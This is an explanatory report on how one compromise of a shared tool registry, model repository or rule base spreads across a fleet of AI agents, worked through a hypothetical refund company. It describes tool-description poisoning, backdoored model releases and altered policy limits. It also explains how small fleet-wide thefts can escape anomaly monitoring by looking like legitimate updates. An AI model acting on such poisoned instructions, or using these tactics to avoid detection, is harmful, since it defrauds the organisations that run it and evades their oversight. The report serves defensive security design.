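# Shared Registries, Model Repositories and Rule Bases in Multi-Agent Systems: How Far One Compromise Spreads

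## What agents share, and what blast radius means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, distinguishes an agent from an ordinary prompt by this loop. Organisations already use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. An organisation with many agents usually has them load their tools, model and rules from central stores instead of equipping each one by hand. This makes a large group of agents easy to set up and change, but anyone who gains control of a central store may be able to change every agent that relies on it.

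A store of this kind is a shared component, meaning anything that several agents load or consult from one source. All the agents that depend on the same shared component form a fleet. They may belong to one company or to thousands of organisations that don't know of one another, and they need not exchange messages. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately built agents to coordinate with each other. But two agents that download the same tool are connected through it, even if nobody planned the connection.

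Governments have begun to treat this as a security issue. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cyber defence agency, announced joint guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and four other national agencies. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), lists system components and integrations among the sources of risk.

### Tools, skills and the Model Context Protocol

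A language model alone only produces text. To look up an order or pay a refund, it needs a tool, which is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for it. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Tools and skills come from outside the agent, and both contain text the model reads and may act on.

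Agents usually connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application in which the agent runs. The host creates clients, and each client connects to exactly one server. The server is the program that provides the tools, either on the same machine or over the internet.

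An exchange begins when the client requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a definition of the inputs it accepts. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, the client sends the call, and the result comes back as more text for the model to read. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes this design as "model-controlled", because the model can find and invoke tools on its own. The list can change, and a client may cache it for as long as the server specifies (five minutes, in the specification's example). The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A company that wants refunds to go out automatically gives up that check and needs other safeguards.

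The standard has spread quickly. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, but Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) is probably right to call MCP the industry standard.

### One company, 1,000 agents

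A hypothetical company has 1,000 customer-service agents that can pay refunds. All are instances of one design, and each has its own conversation. A number that large is plausible, since HKU SPACE's *The future of managing agents at scale*, which reproduces an Amazon announcement, describes enterprises with hundreds or thousands of agents. The company keeps three central stores.

The agents find their refund tool in a registry, which is a catalogue where agents find, and often download, tools, skills, packages or other agents. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made one such product, Agent Registry, generally available in August 2026, with approval workflows for new entries and the option of one registry for a whole organisation. AWS says that agents as well as people can search it (AWS, 2026).

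There are also public registries, which private ones often draw on. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the official catalogue of public MCP servers, which is still in preview. Each entry gives a server's name and either its web address or a pointer to a package on npm, PyPI or Docker Hub, which are general software stores. The registry itself holds no code. Marketplaces are supposed to copy its entries, perhaps once an hour, and agents' host applications are supposed to read the marketplaces. The registry checks that publishers own the names they publish under, but leaves code scanning to the package stores and marketplaces. A company can add its own catalogue at the end of this chain. One reason, given in Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server*, is to control which servers its AI tools may use. A component's upstream is the source that feeds it or its copies, so the company's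 registry has an upstream that has an upstream of its own.

The model comes from a model repository, which stores versions of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour). MLflow, an open-source example, numbers each version and lets a team attach a movable label such as "champion" to one of them. Production systems request whichever version has that label. When the team moves the label to another version, all 1,000 agents switch to it the next time their servers load the model. If the company rents its model over the internet, the vendor's repository serves the same purpose.

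The refund limit sits in a rule base, the central set of policies, filters and approval limits that agents must follow. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives nearly the same example, a refund tool that only one named user may operate and only for refunds of $500 or less. The check runs outside the agent's own code. In AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, software intercepts each tool call and checks it against the policies before the tool runs, so an agent that has misread its instructions or been tricked by a customer still cannot exceed the limit. Teams set a boundary once, and it applies to all their agents.

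A mistake in a shared rule base also affects every agent that uses it. The policy AWS published permits only refunds below $500, although the stated requirement would allow a refund of exactly $500. That error would annoy a few customers if it were in one agent, but in a shared rule base it affects all 1,000 agents.

Other shared components work similarly. A gateway is a server that agents' tool calls pass through, and AWS enforces its policies there. A credential store holds the passwords and keys agents use to log in to other systems. Shared memory is a store of notes that agents write and later read, so it changes during ordinary work without anyone publishing a new version. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), a list from a software-security non-profit, has separate entries for supply chains, abused credentials and poisoned memory.

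### Outage and compromise

A shared component can stop working, which is an outage, or keep running but serve the wrong content. A compromise is an unauthorised change to a component or unauthorised control over it.

Lost policies are easier to notice than altered ones. The AWS policy engine denies any request that no policy permits, so if a rule base lost its policies, refunds would stop, customers would complain, and the company would soon know. If an intruder instead raised the refund limit from $500 to $50,000, refunds would continue, every check would pass, and the log would show properly approved payments.

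A single point of failure is a part that stops the whole system when it stops, while a single point of compromise is a part that gives an intruder influence over the whole system when it is taken over. One component is often both, and fixing the first problem can leave the second in place. For example, a standby copy of the rule base can take over when the main one goes down, but it has to stay up to date with the main one to be useful, so it also copies the altered $50,000 limit. The standby is also another machine that an intruder could break into. An older backup can restore the right figure if somebody notices the change and knows which backup predates it.

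*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats, describes several single points of compromise. In one scenario, a false performance record in a tool registry influences every agent that chooses its tools there. In another, one stolen credential for a shared build pipeline lets an attacker alter all the agents at once. Reid and colleagues describe a larger case in which an attacker takes over a popular community-run tool server, and within hours agents at dozens of organisations with no business relationship are running the same malicious instructions. These are all reasoned scenarios, so they show that a compromise could reach a whole fleet, but not how often it would.

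### Blast radius and three measures of reach

This reach is usually called the blast radius, a phrase borrowed from explosives. *Blast Radius* (2021), a blog post on data-centre design, quotes a definition of it as "the extent of an incident's impact". The post recounts how Peter DeSantis of Amazon explained a change in the company's backup power. Large units had needed a dedicated room, where a problem could affect a great deal of equipment, so Amazon put a small unit in each rack instead.

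In a multi-agent system, the blast radius is the set of agents, data and actions that one compromise or fault can affect. The actions matter as much as the number of agents. If a bad model shared by 1,000 agents starts to approve every request, but the rule base still caps each refund at $500, one refund from each agent costs the company at most $500,000. A compromise of the rule base affects the same 1,000 agents and also removes the cap.

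Even the number of affected agents is ambiguous. Suppose an intruder replaces the refund tool in the registry at nine in the morning and the company removes it at eleven. Any of the 1,000 agents could have loaded the bad version in those two hours, but only 400 did, because the others were still running a copy from the day before. Of those 400, 30 paid money to the wrong account before the company stopped them.

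| Measure | Agents it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exposed | Those that could have loaded the bad component | 1,000 (100%) |
| Agents that loaded it | Those that actually took it in | 400 (40%) |
| Agents through which harm occurred | Those that then leaked data, moved money or did other damage | 30 (3%) |

All three numbers correctly describe the same morning, so a figure for blast radius means little without one of these labels. The drop from 1,000 to 400 comes from timing, caches and version rules. The drop from 400 to 30 has other causes, such as how the model responds to the bad component, what the agent is allowed to do and whether a customer wanted a refund.

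*CARI* (2026) defines blast radius as the share of all agents that are compromised. Its October 2026 experiment tested ten coding agents that belonged to different developers and all used a backend service controlled by one malicious developer. Over 15 runs per model, the mean blast radius was 84.7% for agents on GPT-5.4-mini, 98.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.7% on Codestral-2508. The set-up sent every agent to the malicious service, and all ten took in the bad content. The percentages therefore measure how often an attack works once it has reached an agent, not what share of a real fleet would have contacted the service. The ten agents also met ten different attacks, so the result describes the reach of one attacker and not of one malicious file.

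### The design question

How should the agents in a fleet get what they all need, so that one compromise reaches few of them and their owners can still run and repair the fleet? Nobody abolishes sharing, because owners need it to run and repair their agents. Amazon argues that without a central registry, companies lose track of which agents they have and teams rebuild what already exists. A central store also spreads repairs as widely as damage. If the company finds that $500 is too generous, it only has to edit one number.

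One position is to keep a single shared component and strictly guard who may change it. Another is to divide the fleet into segments, where each group of agents has its own instance of the component. At the extreme, every agent has its own instance, called a per-agent copy. The third is to keep the component shared but verify what it serves, for example by pinning, which fixes the exact version or content hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) that an agent may load.

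Real designs mix these. For shared tool registries, Reid and colleagues want operators to vet tools and publishers to sign their releases, so that agents can check where a tool came from. The positions still recommend different things when money and attention run short, and they part on four points:

1. How far real compromises have spread. If past compromises of shared stores harmed only a small part of the agents exposed, the case for dividing the fleet is weaker.
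2. Whether isolated agents do better in experiments. Isolation should stop bad content from travelling, but agents that share nothing may also do their work less well.
3. Whether separate copies fail separately. Ten segments that take updates from one upstream may all receive the same bad update. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate parts fail for one underlying reason.
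4. Whether defenders can repair a fleet faster than a compromise spreads. That depends on revocation, the withdrawal of a component or credential so that agents stop using it, and on staged rollout, in which a change goes to a small part of the fleet first and widens only if nothing goes wrong. A single store makes revocation simple, while 1,000 per-agent copies may need 1,000 repairs.

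## How one compromise reaches every agent

Agents act on what their registry, model repository and rule base provide, so an intruder who can change one of these stores doesn't have to break into the agents themselves. In the company with 1,000 refund agents, a single change to any of the three stores can reach every agent. The stores differ in how soon a change takes effect and in what else has to go wrong before money leaves the company.

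Repeating each attack against one isolated agent shows how much of the damage comes from sharing. This agent has the same design and does the same work, but it keeps its own copy of the refund tool, the model and the refund limit, and it logs in to the payment system with its own key. The intruder makes the same change to the private copy. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, by Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (March 2026), gives the fullest published version of this comparison, but supports it with argument rather than measurement.

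### The registry: an altered tool

An intruder can alter the text that describes a tool or the code that runs when an agent uses it. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), a study of twelve widely used agent frameworks, considers an attacker who controls the descriptions of a tool and its inputs, as well as the results it returns. The altered text reaches agents through packages, registry entries and shared configuration files, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's machines. At the refund company, a few added words could steer the model towards paying one account. Models do act on such text. Reid and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found poisoned tool descriptions highly effective on live MCP servers, and Qu and colleagues, who hid malicious content in skill documentation and got it past the defences of four major agent frameworks.

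New descriptions of tools and skills take effect quickly. Agents that connect through MCP receive a new tool description when their client next refreshes its tool list, which may be within minutes. According to *Skills registry threat models* (2026), most loaders (the programs that install skills and feed them to agents) show the model every installed skill's description at every turn, even if the agent never uses the skill.

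New code usually takes longer because it has to be installed first. But loaders commonly update skills at the next launch, and most skills registries offer a new version to agents as soon as its publisher uploads it. If the tool runs on a remote server, the change takes effect without any wait. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, points out that a compromised server affects every agent that connects to it.

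The change is easy to miss because the loader applies a tool's original approval to anything that later appears under the same name. *Skills registry threat models* gives the example of a small update that starts to require a cloud access key. Most loaders accept this without asking anyone, and to the agent the skill looks as if it had always needed the key. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) observes that a hijacked skill also keeps its good ratings and existing users.

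*MCP-DPT* (2026), which sorts MCP defences by the layer they protect, points out that once a bad component is in the registry, later layers may run it correctly and still produce unsafe results. For example, an agent calls a compromised tool, the payment goes through, and the monitoring software records a success.

An intruder who can't alter the trusted tool may be able to publish a competing one. Some agents search a registry and choose a tool themselves, based largely on its description. *Skills registry threat models* reports tests in which four models chose a skill with a manipulated description over an equivalent original 77.6% of the time on average. This attack only works on agents that choose their own tools, so it wouldn't affect the refund agents, which all load one named tool.

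The same change made to the isolated agent's private copy reaches one agent instead of up to 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the definitions are stored. A shared registry controls how every agent understands its tools, whereas poisoning definitions built into a single agent affects only that agent.

The intruder also collects fewer credentials from an isolated agent. A skill runs with whatever permissions its agent has, so an altered tool could gather 1,000 payment keys from the fleet but just one from the isolated agent. If the whole fleet shares one key, the intruder can get it from the first agent that loads the tool. When only the isolated agent is attacked, the company still has 1,000 agents with the original description, so anyone who compares the two texts will find the added words.

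### The model repository: a malicious minor release

Software teams rarely want to approve every small update by hand, so they often let a program accept a range of versions. One such range is "^1.2.0", a notation from npm, the main store of JavaScript packages. Version numbers there have three parts: by convention, the first rises when a release breaks existing programs, the second when it adds features and the third when it only fixes bugs (*Pinning Is Futile*, 2025). The caret accepts changes to the second and third numbers (*Dependency Update Strategies and Package Characteristics*, 2023), so "^1.2.0" allows 1.2.1 and 1.3.0 but not 2.0.0, and npm installs the newest version that fits.

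The versioning convention protects programs from accidental breakage. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) explains that users should take compatible upgrades because these ought to carry no risk of breaking anything. But the publisher chooses the version number, which doesn't show whether the contents are safe.

Suppose the refund company's model loaders follow the npm convention and request version "^1.2.0" from the repository. An intruder with publishing rights uploads a malicious model as version 1.3.0. Every loader will then load it instead of the good version, because it is the newest version that matches the request. A repository with movable labels, such as MLflow, has the same weakness, since whoever moves the "champion" label chooses the model for every agent that uses that label.

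A server switches versions when it next loads the model, so one that already holds version 1.2.0 in memory keeps running that version until somebody restarts the server. Coding agents may pick up new versions sooner. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that rebuilds its list of exact software versions while repairing a failed build, which can bring in a malicious minor release that the old list excluded.

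Large fleets usually restart in batches. Nguyen and colleagues note that these rolling updates can take hours, during which agents give different answers to the same input. If the refund company restarted 100 agents an hour, the bad model would take ten hours to reach all 1,000.

Nobody can see the change by looking at the weights, which are a very long list of numbers. Ordinary tests may not reveal it either, because a model with a backdoor can behave normally until a particular phrase or situation triggers it. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a small fraction of the examples that trained a model to work as an agent. The backdoors survived later training and leaked confidential information with over 80% success. Staff also expect a new version to answer a little differently, so they can attribute anything odd to the update.

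An intruder may not need publishing rights to replace a shared model. Nguyen and colleagues describe ten agents that can all read from and write to one folder of models. Anyone who takes over one agent can replace the model for all ten, so the folder's security depends on the least secure agent.

If the isolated agent loads the malicious release, the attack changes only that agent's model. Comparing its answers with those of healthy agents is less useful than it was with the altered tool, because the clean and malicious models may give the same answer to every question that lacks the trigger. The healthy agents are more useful as reviewers. Many designs have a second agent check the first one's decisions, and a clean reviewer might question a refund that makes no sense. But a reviewer that loads its model from the same repository has the same backdoor. Shared memory creates a similar problem.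 In an experiment in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a reviewer that read the same store as the acting agent went wrong in 341 of the 354 runs in which the acting agent did.

### The rule base: a refund limit of $50,000

An intruder can raise the refund limit from $500 to $50,000 by editing one number. The agents don't need to download anything, because software in front of the payment tool checks the limit whenever an agent requests a refund. The new limit therefore applies to the next request from any of the 1,000 agents. This is the fastest of the three routes and the only one that reaches all the agents at once.

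A higher limit leads to a payment above $500 only if a customer asks for one and the agent agrees. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests this situation with a customer who is due $1,200 when the ceiling is $500. The right response was to pay nothing and escalate the request. Agents with no enforced ceiling still did this in 57 of 60 runs, so the models' own judgement provides some protection.

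When the platform enforced the limit, it blocked one attempt to exceed it, by an agent running on a Ministral model. A limit of $50,000 would have let that payment through. In nine other runs, agents issued an unrequested refund of exactly $500, apparently because that was the most the limit allowed. They might have paid the full $1,200 under a higher limit.

Suppose that one in every 100 oversized requests gets past the model. If the intruder's accomplices send one $50,000 request to each of the 1,000 agents, about ten will succeed, and the company will lose $500,000 within minutes. A single request to the isolated agent has a 1% chance of success, so the expected loss is $500. The accomplices could make 1,000 attempts on the isolated agent, but if it handles one conversation at a time and each takes five minutes, this would take about 83 hours, giving the company more than three days to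 notice.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, demonstrates a similar combination in a purchase. A new release loosens the rule for when an agent must refer a proposed purchase back to the user. A merchant's terms then supply a plausible excuse, and the user, who set a $50 limit, gets a request to approve up to $80, payable to anyone. The attack requires both the loosened rule and the misleading merchant.

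The altered limit is hard to spot because every check still passes. An intruder might also leave the $500 limit unchanged. In some rule bases a specific rule overrides a general one, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by adding a narrower rule. Anyone who looked up the general limit would still find $500.

They also describe safety checks that let responses through when the checking service is overloaded. If a shared rule base works the same way, an outage can loosen the rules for a whole fleet, just as a compromise can.

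When the intruder edits the isolated agent's own limit, that agent starts to pay large refunds while 1,000 others stop at $500. Anybody who sorts the day's refunds by agent will see it. With a stolen login to the isolated agent's settings, the intruder can also change the limit for only one agent, whereas an administrator's login to the rule base would let them change it for 1,000. This advantage disappears if the same password opens every agent's settings, so private copies need separate logins to help much here.

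### Why a fleet-wide change looks like an update

Monitoring software often looks for agents that behave differently from the rest. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents pays about $4,000 a day in refunds, with a standard deviation of $400 between agents. If one agent pays $6,000, it is five standard deviations above the average, far outside normal variation. If all 1,000 pay $6,000, the average rises too, so no agent stands out.

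The company can still compare today's refunds with yesterday's, and it would easily notice a jump in the total from $4 million to $6 million. But the jump doesn't show whether an intruder caused it, because a legitimate update also comes from the central store and changes every agent in the same way at about the same time. If the company makes its returns policy more generous, for example, refunds rise across the fleet. An engineer who sees all the agents change together will reasonably guess that a colleague released an update. The release log may seem to confirm this, because the intruder's version is in the log too.

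A patient intruder can keep each theft too small to prompt an investigation. An increase of 5%, or $200 per agent per day, is half a standard deviation and would be invisible in any single agent. Across the fleet it comes to $200,000 a day, which a company might attribute to a busy week. The same increase in the isolated agent would be equally hard to notice but yields only $200 a day. Sharing therefore makes small thefts worthwhile, as well as making large ones possible.

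Frequent releases make matters worse. Nguyen and colleagues argue that weekly automated updates leave no stable baseline, because the fleet is always partly new. Shared credentials also remove evidence. In one of their examples, 20 agents share a database password, and a suspicious query for salary data appears in the log. Because the log shows only that password, investigators can't tell whether the query came from the HR assistant, the analyst or the payroll agent. An isolated agent with its own password would have been easy to identify.

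Evidence from outside the fleet can still expose the change. Customers may complain, or the bank may question the payments. Agents still on the old version would also provide a comparison. The refund company happens to have some during its ten-hour restart, and a staged rollout would keep some on the old version deliberately.

### How far to trust the comparisons

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty wrote their catalogue in response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards institute. They first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. Then they prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part, and it produced about 1,700 candidates. They organised the threats into 193 main items in nine categories and scored 16 security frameworks on how well each covers them. According to the abstract, domain experts validated the threats. The method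 section describes a first round of review by one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI.

None of the comparisons between a fleet and a single agent is based on measurement. The prompts also required the AI model to explain why each threat differs from the known risks of single systems, so the entries would almost certainly describe a difference even if sharing made none.

Many of the comparisons change two things at once. The entry on registries, for example, compares many agents that share a registry with one agent whose tool definitions are built in. But a company's only agent is just as exposed if it loads its tools from a public registry that other companies' agents also use, while a thousand agents with separate, built-in definitions would be unaffected by a change to that registry. The number of agents a company runs matters less than how many agents use the same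 source.

The scores for the 16 frameworks are also hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework covers a majority of any single category, yet that the best one, from OWASP, reaches 65.3% coverage overall. Both can only be true if the 65.3% is not the share of threats covered but of something else, probably the points available.

The direction of the differences in the registry, model and rule-base comparisons is still easy to accept because it follows from how agents load these components, but the size of those differences is much less certain.

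### Spread from a common source and spread by message

In all three routes, the agents take the bad component from one place and pass nothing to each other. Reid and colleagues call this infrastructural propagation. A compromise can also travel from agent to agent by message, which they call social propagation because it relies on an agent's default trust in what another agent sends it. They add a third kind, in which many agents react to the same public signal, such as a price or a reputation score, and their reactions become part of the signal.

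How far a compromise spreads by message depends on how many others each affected agent affects in turn. If the average is two, and no agent gets the message twice, one compromised agent becomes three after the first round of passing, seven after the second and 1,023 after the ninth. If the average is one half, the spread dies out, and the expected total is two agents, including the first. A common source, by contrast, can reach all 1,000 refund agents even if they never exchange messages, and the number affected depends on how many load the component before somebody removes it.

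The right remedy depends on whether a compromise spreads through a shared resource or through messages between agents. Blocking messages doesn't protect agents from a poisoned registry, and they can still be misled by a persuasive message if each has its own copy of a tool. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, three agents shared a memory store that still held a withdrawn policy, and on average 1.32 of them went wrong. Stopping the acting agent from recording its decisions, so that the others could no longer read them, only lowered the average to 1.23, which suggests that most of the errors came from the store itself.

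In OWASP's December 2025 list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues place poisoned runtime components, such as the altered tool and the malicious model, under supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), and spoofed messages between agents under insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07). Cascading failures (ASI08), in which false signals move through automated pipelines and do more damage as they go, may follow any of the three routes. For example, a refund agent's bad decisions might feed into the company's accounts, and other agents might then act on the figures.

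The altered refund limit has no obvious entry of its own, but it fits under ASI04 if the rules came from an outside supplier, and under identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) if the intruder used a stolen administrator's login.

Other catalogues distinguish less clearly between spread from a common source and spread by message. FINOS's *Multi-agent trust boundary violations*, from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, separates hub-and-spoke attacks from chain reactions, in which each compromised agent opens the way to the next. This distinction is similar, except that the hub is an agent that coordinates the others. A second FINOS catalogue groups harmful messages, contaminated shared resources and cascading failures under a single threat that applies to agent registries. A company that relied on that entry alone could protect its message channels and wrongly believe that it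 had dealt with its registry.

An attack that spreads through a shared resource can go on to spread through messages, and vice versa. Reid and colleagues describe agents that summarise a poisoned tool's output and pass the summary, with its malicious instructions, to agents that never used the tool. In the shared model folder example, a message that takes over one of the ten agents gives the intruder write access to the folder, and the other nine load the altered model without receiving any message.

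## The case for one well-guarded shared component

Designers of central registries and policy services know that one compromise could reach a whole fleet. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for running many agents, lists blast radius among the main risks of its centralised version. It still includes that version because a central service gives a company consistent policy, a unified registry and simpler audits. Other designers accept the same risk, mostly because they think a large fleet without central management is worse.

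### What a central store makes possible

Microsoft has hundreds of thousands of agents running internally, too many for anyone to keep an up-to-date list by hand. It uses a central registry, part of its Agent 365 product, to find out who owns each agent, how people use it and where it poses a risk, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026).

A registry also gives a company one place to check entries before agents rely on them. In its reference architecture for multi-agent systems, Microsoft recommends evaluating each new agent before it joins the registry, then calling it regularly to confirm that it still works and that its entry is accurate.

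A central decision point can use more information than separate systems can. Without one, the network, the login system and the database each judge an agent's request separately, using only part of the relevant information. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a single decision point that takes into account who delegated the task and what the agent has already read. It could stop an agent that has opened a confidential file from emailing outsiders, even if it would normally allow either action on its own. It also produces one record of the decision and of what each system then did, so an investigator doesn't have to piece together several logs.

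Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, argue that an agent can't reliably block its own leaks once an attacker has manipulated it, so its rules must sit where it can't reach them. They borrow their solution from Ethane, a 2007 network design in which a central controller set the rules and simple switches enforced them. A central service called the control plane writes the policy and sends it to a small program (a sidecar) beside each agent. The sidecar intercepts every outgoing message and tool call and allows it, removes part of it, denies it or asks the user. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for industrial sites. The control plane takes no part in individual decisions, so actions don't all have to pass through one machine, although every sidecar still gets its rules from one place.

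Microsoft's *Agents as a Modular Monolith* (2025), a chapter of the same reference architecture, makes the strongest claim of uniformity, describing policy enforcement and versioning as "inherently centralized". But it is about agents that share one codebase and run as one application, so they all change version together, and even a minor change means redeploying the whole system. A registry that serves separately built agents can't guarantee the same uniformity, because some agents may hold an old copy of an entry or bypass the registry.

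Central stores also save skilled labour. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual book by an IBM France architect, gives an illustrative budget of €450,000 a year for governing agents in a system of 500 components. Two full-time specialists account for €270,000 of that. The figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but at the same rate, ten stores with two specialists each would cost €2.7 million a year in staff. A company that kept only two specialists would have to divide their time between all ten stores.

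At the refund company, an intruder who raised the limit could steal about $500,000 from 1,000 agents. If a well-guarded central rule base has a 0.5% chance of being compromised each year, the expected annual loss is $2,500. Suppose the company instead runs ten neglected rule bases, each serving 100 agents. A compromise of one would cost only $50,000, but if each has a 2% chance of being compromised each year, the expected annual loss is 10 × 2% × $50,000, or $10,000.

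The number of stores cancels out of this calculation, so the central store has the lower expected loss whenever it is less likely to be compromised than a typical separate store. It may not be less likely, since a store that controls 1,000 agents is a more valuable target and will attract more attacks. Expected loss also doesn't reflect the worst case, since only the central store can lose the full $500,000 in one compromise.

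### Agents without a registry still share sources

Many companies never choose between central and separate stores. *Governing Agent Sprawl* (KimVaddi, 2026), a Microsoft post, describes how companies welcome their first few agents and then lose control as more teams build their own. Microsoft's *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026) lists this sprawl, exposed data and security holes among the risks of letting employees build agents without guardrails, but also warns that strict rules discourage useful experiments. As a compromise, Microsoft gives less technical staff tools that can only retrieve information and lets software engineers build agents that take action.

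Advocates of registries can argue that sprawl creates dangerous common dependencies too, and makes them harder to trace. Suppose the refund company closes its registry and lets 40 teams equip their own agents. The teams still need a payment tool, and 30 of them install the same popular package from a public store. A compromise of that package reaches the agents of all 30 teams, much as a compromise of the registry would have. But the company now has no list of those teams, so its security staff must ask all 40 what they installed, and some won't know.

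The argument is convincing about the need for an inventory, although a registry can miss agents too. The developer pratikdhanave points out in *MAF agent registry convention* that the agent catalogue in Microsoft's Foundry platform only covers agents that Foundry manages. An agent that uses a model running on someone's own computer wouldn't appear in it.

A bigger weakness is that an inventory doesn't have to supply the tools it lists. The refund company could keep one list of everything its agents use while each team loads from its own store. An intruder who altered that list could hide an agent from the security staff but couldn't change what the agent runs. So the sprawl argument justifies central records but not, by itself, central distribution.

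### Persona Guardrail: separate allowlists in one registry

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to keep customer-facing agents to their intended work. A ride-booking assistant, for example, shouldn't give medical advice. A language model checks each request before it reaches the agent and each reply before it reaches the customer, and allows or blocks it. The model relies on an allowlist, which describes in ordinary language what the agent is for, and a blocklist of things to refuse.

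Each agent has its own allowlist. An AI model drafts it from the agent's code, tools and instructions, and the system's operators extend it after observing real traffic. The registry keeps every version. When a list goes into use, the system takes a snapshot of it, so later edits don't affect the running agent. A new version must pass tests on three sets of examples and a human review. It then runs in shadow mode, where its decisions aren't enforced, before a limited live trial.

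The agents share the registry, the model that makes the decisions and a blocklist of common attacks, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. When one agent meets a new kind of attack, staff can add it to the blocklist once and protect every agent. Pal and colleagues chose this design because separate guardrails become hard to manage as the number of agents grows. A mistake in one agent's allowlist affects only that agent, whereas a mistake in the blocklist or a bad replacement for the model affects them all.

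PAGE, a benchmark built to evaluate the guardrail, uses four example agents that handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. The main comparison used 2,000 messages, 1,004 that the guardrail should allow and 996 that it should block. About half of the 996 were attacks, and the rest were outside the agent's job, such as a sensible travel request sent to the banking agent.

| What the guardrail model received | Overall accuracy | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages wrongly blocked |
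|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| First allowlist | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Refined allowlist | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The allowlist alone, which differs between agents, gave the best accuracy. Adding a blocklist cut wrong approvals from 47 to 20 but raised wrong refusals from 36 to 82. Pal and colleagues conclude that the blocklist adds nothing useful, though a bank more concerned about fraud than about inconveniencing customers might disagree.

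The benchmark's labels come from the same allowlists that the guardrail uses, which somewhat favours the allowlist over the model that had only a general description and had to infer the boundary. Overfitting is less of a worry, because the first allowlist scored 92.4% on one half of the messages and a version refined from its mistakes scored 96.0% on the other half. Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of messages and wrongly allows less than 2%.

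None of these tests compares a central registry with separate ones. The same allowlists would presumably score just as well in 40 separate files. But Persona Guardrail does show that a company can manage its rules centrally and still give each agent different ones.

The evaluation also assumes that the infrastructure is uncompromised, so it doesn't test what happens if an intruder alters the registry. Another experiment suggests what an intruder could gain just by reading it. Pal and colleagues had other AI models attack the guardrail with varying amounts of inside knowledge, and an exact copy of the allowlist helped them most. When the most capable attacker had that copy, the guardrail blocked just over 85% of its attacks, compared with at least 90% in the other tests. The attacking models often refused to write attacks, so a determined person might do better. Pal and colleagues consider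 such a leak unlikely, but a thief who copied the central registry would have every agent's allowlist.

### Diviner: a registry entry that grants no access

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that investigate infrastructure failures at Meta. Their registries contain skills, tools and workflows (plans that link several skills). Every entry has an owner, a version and a stated scope. An entry establishes "identity and review history, not correctness or authorization", so finding a tool in the registry doesn't give an agent permission to use it on any particular data.

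An agent searches short descriptions, and the system loads the version the agent selects and records the choice. The agent gets a small set of tools for its current task, and the system removes known tools that could change infrastructure or publish new registry entries. If the agent queries a log or a database, the service that holds the data checks again whether to allow the request. Human engineers decide how to fix the failure.

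These limits would contain much of the harm from a compromised registry. A malicious skill could misdirect the investigations of every agent that selected it and misuse data those agents were already allowed to read, but it couldn't open a database whose own checks blocked the request.

Diviner also qualifies the argument about expert attention, because it keeps the registry and its procedures central but draws the expertise from the people who run each service. Ghosh and colleagues say that a central team can't maintain every diagnostic procedure, because services differ and keep changing. So the people who run each service write the entries for it. Proposed updates must work on recorded data from past incidents, and then the entry's owner must approve them. More than 100 update cycles produced about 30 proposals for new skills, and every change that Meta adopted had passed both checks.

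Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that Ghosh and colleagues scored, and a useful direction in 60%. Incidents where engineers used it took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. That comparison is observational and covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the registry contributed.

The refund company's check on each payment follows the same principle and limits a poisoned tool to $500 at a time. But that limit is set in the rule base, which the company can't protect in the same way because its purpose is to authorise actions.

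### Who can change the rule base?

Whoever controls a central rule base can switch off its protection for every agent, and Goujon acknowledges that a policy change takes effect immediately. Tran and colleagues put their control plane where the agents can't access it but don't discuss an intruder who reaches it another way.

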